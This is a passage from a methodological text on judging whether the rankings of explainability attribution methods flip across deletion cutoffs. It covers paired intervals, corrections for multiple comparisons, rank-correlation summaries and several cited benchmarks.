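| 50% | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.029 | −0.077 to −0.023 |

The results show that B is better at 50%, where the interval for its lead of 0.050 is well above zero. They don't show that the ranking flips. The averages change order between 10% and 20%, but the interval for A's largest lead, 0.020, includes zero, so A may not truly lead at any cutoff.

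To show that a ranking flips, a comparison needs evidence that A clearly leads at one cutoff and B clearly leads at another. A change in the gap is not enough. A's advantage falls by 0.07 between 5% and 50%, and this change may well be real, but the gap would also change if the methods were tied at 5% and B led at 50%.

More inputs would help. If A's true lead at the 5% cutoff is 0.02, an experiment needs about 440 inputs to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, or about 660 with the correction for five cutoffs.

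The intervals must come from paired differences, because some inputs give high scores to every method. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, separate error bars would extend 0.042 on either side of each average. They would overlap at the 50% cutoff, even though the paired interval clearly favours B.

An interval that includes zero does not show that two methods are equal either. To claim a tie, the experimenter has to state in advance the largest gap that would not matter. If that margin is 0.04, A and B are effectively tied at 10% and 20%, where even the corrected intervals lie between −0.04 and 0.04.

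### Correcting for many cutoffs

Each extra cutoff adds another chance of a false lead. If two methods are equally good, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Tests at nested cutoffs aren't independent, because the words deleted at 10% are also among those deleted at 20%, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. Comparing every pair of five methods at five cutoffs takes 50 tests, because there are ten pairs.

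The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For five cutoffs, this gives the 99% intervals in the last column of the table, where B's lead at the 30% cutoff is no longer clear.

Two other corrections are common, and they disagree about that lead:

- **Holm's method** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. B's lead at 50% passes easily. The lead at 30% has a p-value of 0.018, above its limit of 0.0125, so it fails.
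- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false leads among those it accepts, instead of the chance of any false lead. Its limit for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02, so the lead at 30% passes.

Holm's method is the safer choice for claiming that a ranking flips, because wrongly finding one method ahead at a single cutoff can create an apparent flip. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for cutoffs to test in a second experiment.

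Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary when results at neighbouring cutoffs are correlated. An experimenter can instead resample the inputs thousands of times, keeping each input's whole curve together, and widen the intervals until 95% of the resampled average curves lie entirely inside them.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026) tested five attribution methods on a classifier that identifies mineral grains from two microscope views. It compared the area over each method's deletion curve with the average for three random orderings of the same grain. Four of the ten comparisons had individual 95% intervals that excluded zero, but none did after correction for all 41 comparisons in the study. For Grad-CAM on one view, the lead over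 random was 0.048, and the correction widened its interval from [0.006, 0.092] to [−0.021, 0.117].

Wood and colleagues conclude that they have established neither a ranking of the methods nor equivalence with random orderings. They had only 30 grains, from 29 slices of rock. They resampled whole slices because grains from one slice share the same preparation and imaging conditions. Sentences from one document should likewise be resampled together.

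A correction for multiple tests is useful only if the tests address the claim. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* corrects for 133 tests, and all of them are significant. But each test compares a method's area with the same method's score at one threshold, so none shows whether LIME's lead of 0.008 over XRAI at the threshold of 0.7 is real.

### Summarising how stable the ranking is

With many methods and cutoffs, a rank correlation gives a compact summary of how well the rankings at two cutoffs agree. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of methods in the same order at both cutoffs minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. On the skin photographs, 5 of the 21 pairs changed order between the lowest and highest cutoffs, so the correlation is (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52.

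Kendall's tau treats all flips alike. With five methods, a single flip between neighbours gives 0.8 whether it involves the best two or the worst two, so the report should also state whether the top method changed. Noise lowers the correlation too. To check for this, the experimenter can split the inputs into random halves, rank the methods on each half at the same cutoff, and correlate the two rankings. If that correlation is no higher than the one between cutoffs, noise may explain the flips.

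*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports two summaries that are easier to read, the share of evaluations in which the winner changes and the average number of places methods move. The paper is about models that predict how cells respond when researchers suppress a gene, rather than attribution. It compares eight methods on six data sets, scoring between 50 and 4,000 of the most affected genes. For a score called Precision, the winner at the largest cutoff differed from the winner at 50 genes in 86.7% of evaluations, and methods moved by 2.58 places on average. For the other three scores, the winner changed in at most a third of evaluations and the average move was less than one place.

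The contrast led Panagopoulos and colleagues to a fault in the evaluation. The software copied each predicted response many times, and a significance test then treated the copies as independent evidence, so very weak effects counted as significant, mostly at large cutoffs. If a ranking changes with the cutoff for one score but not for others, that may be a reason to check the score before interpreting the flips.

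### What larger benchmarks do

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds. It covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and data set. For each metric, the paper takes the median score for every pairing of model and data set, averages these medians and ranks the methods. It then reports each method's mean rank, median rank and standard deviation of ranks across the metrics.

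The standard deviation of a method's ranks shows disagreement between metrics that the mean and median do not. Across 11 faithfulness metrics on images, integrated gradients and LRP attention (attention combined with relevance propagation) both have a mean rank of 7.5 and a median rank of 6. But the standard deviation is 3.8 for integrated gradients and 6.0 for LRP attention, which ranks first on three metrics and last on sufficiency.

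Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, the metrics did so in 44% of cases on average. The share was 100% for expected gradients (also called GradientSHAP) and 0% for occlusion.

Like Meta-Rank, LATEC does not deal with cutoffs directly. It reduces each deletion curve to a single number before ranking, so the ranking doesn't show whether curves cross. The same summary, the mean and standard deviation of a method's ranks, could be applied across cutoffs. A method that ranks first at two cutoffs and fifth at two others has the same mean rank, 3, as a method that always ranks third, but its standard deviation is 2 rather than 0. Readers would still need the curves to see whether it does well at small or large cutoffs.

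Chan and colleagues compare the diagnosticity of six metrics. For each of three text data sets and two classifiers, they drew 8,000 pairs, each made up of an explanation from an attribution method and a set of random scores. The table shows how often each metric ranked the attribution method's explanation above the random scores, and the average number of model runs it needed.

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
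|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, five cutoffs | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency, five cutoffs | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with single-token deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens deleted before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the tokens' scores and the model's probability as tokens are added from least to most important. The metric that checks whether deleting one token changes the predicted class does badly because the class rarely changes, so most pairs tie. This doesn't show that one token is a poor cutoff for comprehensiveness, which also measures small falls in probability.

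Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and their results support using a short grid of cutoffs, since five runs did at least as well as dozens. But they don't report results for single cutoffs, so we can't tell which part of the grid is most informative. Their measure, diagnosticity, tests whether a metric rates a method's scores above random ones, which is easier than ranking two good methods. Diagnosticity also depends on the setting, since Zhao and Aletras found a value about half as high for comprehensiveness with the same five cutoffs.

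### What the 2026 checklist asks for

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, which divide a prediction among the features. Several items apply to a comparison across cutoffs. Authors should state what counts as a feature, because 10% of words is not 10% of word pieces, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They should also give random seeds and measures of uncertainty where possible. The ninth item is to report at least one measure of faithfulness, such as comprehensiveness or the area under an insertion curve, and at least one of stability.

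Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist omits the cutoff, the grid and the rounding rule. Their table of what each metric requires lists a radius for one stability measure and a noise distribution for one faithfulness measure, but "none" for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One of their examples of a complete report gives an insertion area of 0.74 but not the number of steps used to compute it. A study could therefore satisfy all ten items and still report comprehensiveness at a single unexplained k. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, and adding a line for the grid and its rounding rule would fill this gap.

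### What the extra detail costs

The number of model runs grows with the number of cutoffs. With 200 inputs, five methods, three random orderings and both tests, one cutoff takes 3,200 runs on altered inputs and six cutoffs take 19,200. Computing the explanations often takes many more runs than testing them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each image, whereas testing one explanation at six cutoffs with both tests takes 12 runs. The added runs matter more for very large models, and for methods that need only one or two runs per explanation.

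The results are also harder to read. Five methods at six cutoffs give 30 scores per test, and splitting by length adds more. The main text can include a plot and one sentence for each important pair of methods, with the full table in an appendix.

A full set of curves also gives authors more freedom in what they emphasise. If B leads from 30% to 50%, they can report that range in the abstract and leave A's lead at 10% to the appendix. They can also call B the winner "at most cutoffs", a claim that depends on how many cutoffs they placed in B's range. Authors can limit this freedom by naming the main cutoff or range in advance, or by giving both methods' ranges wherever they state the result.
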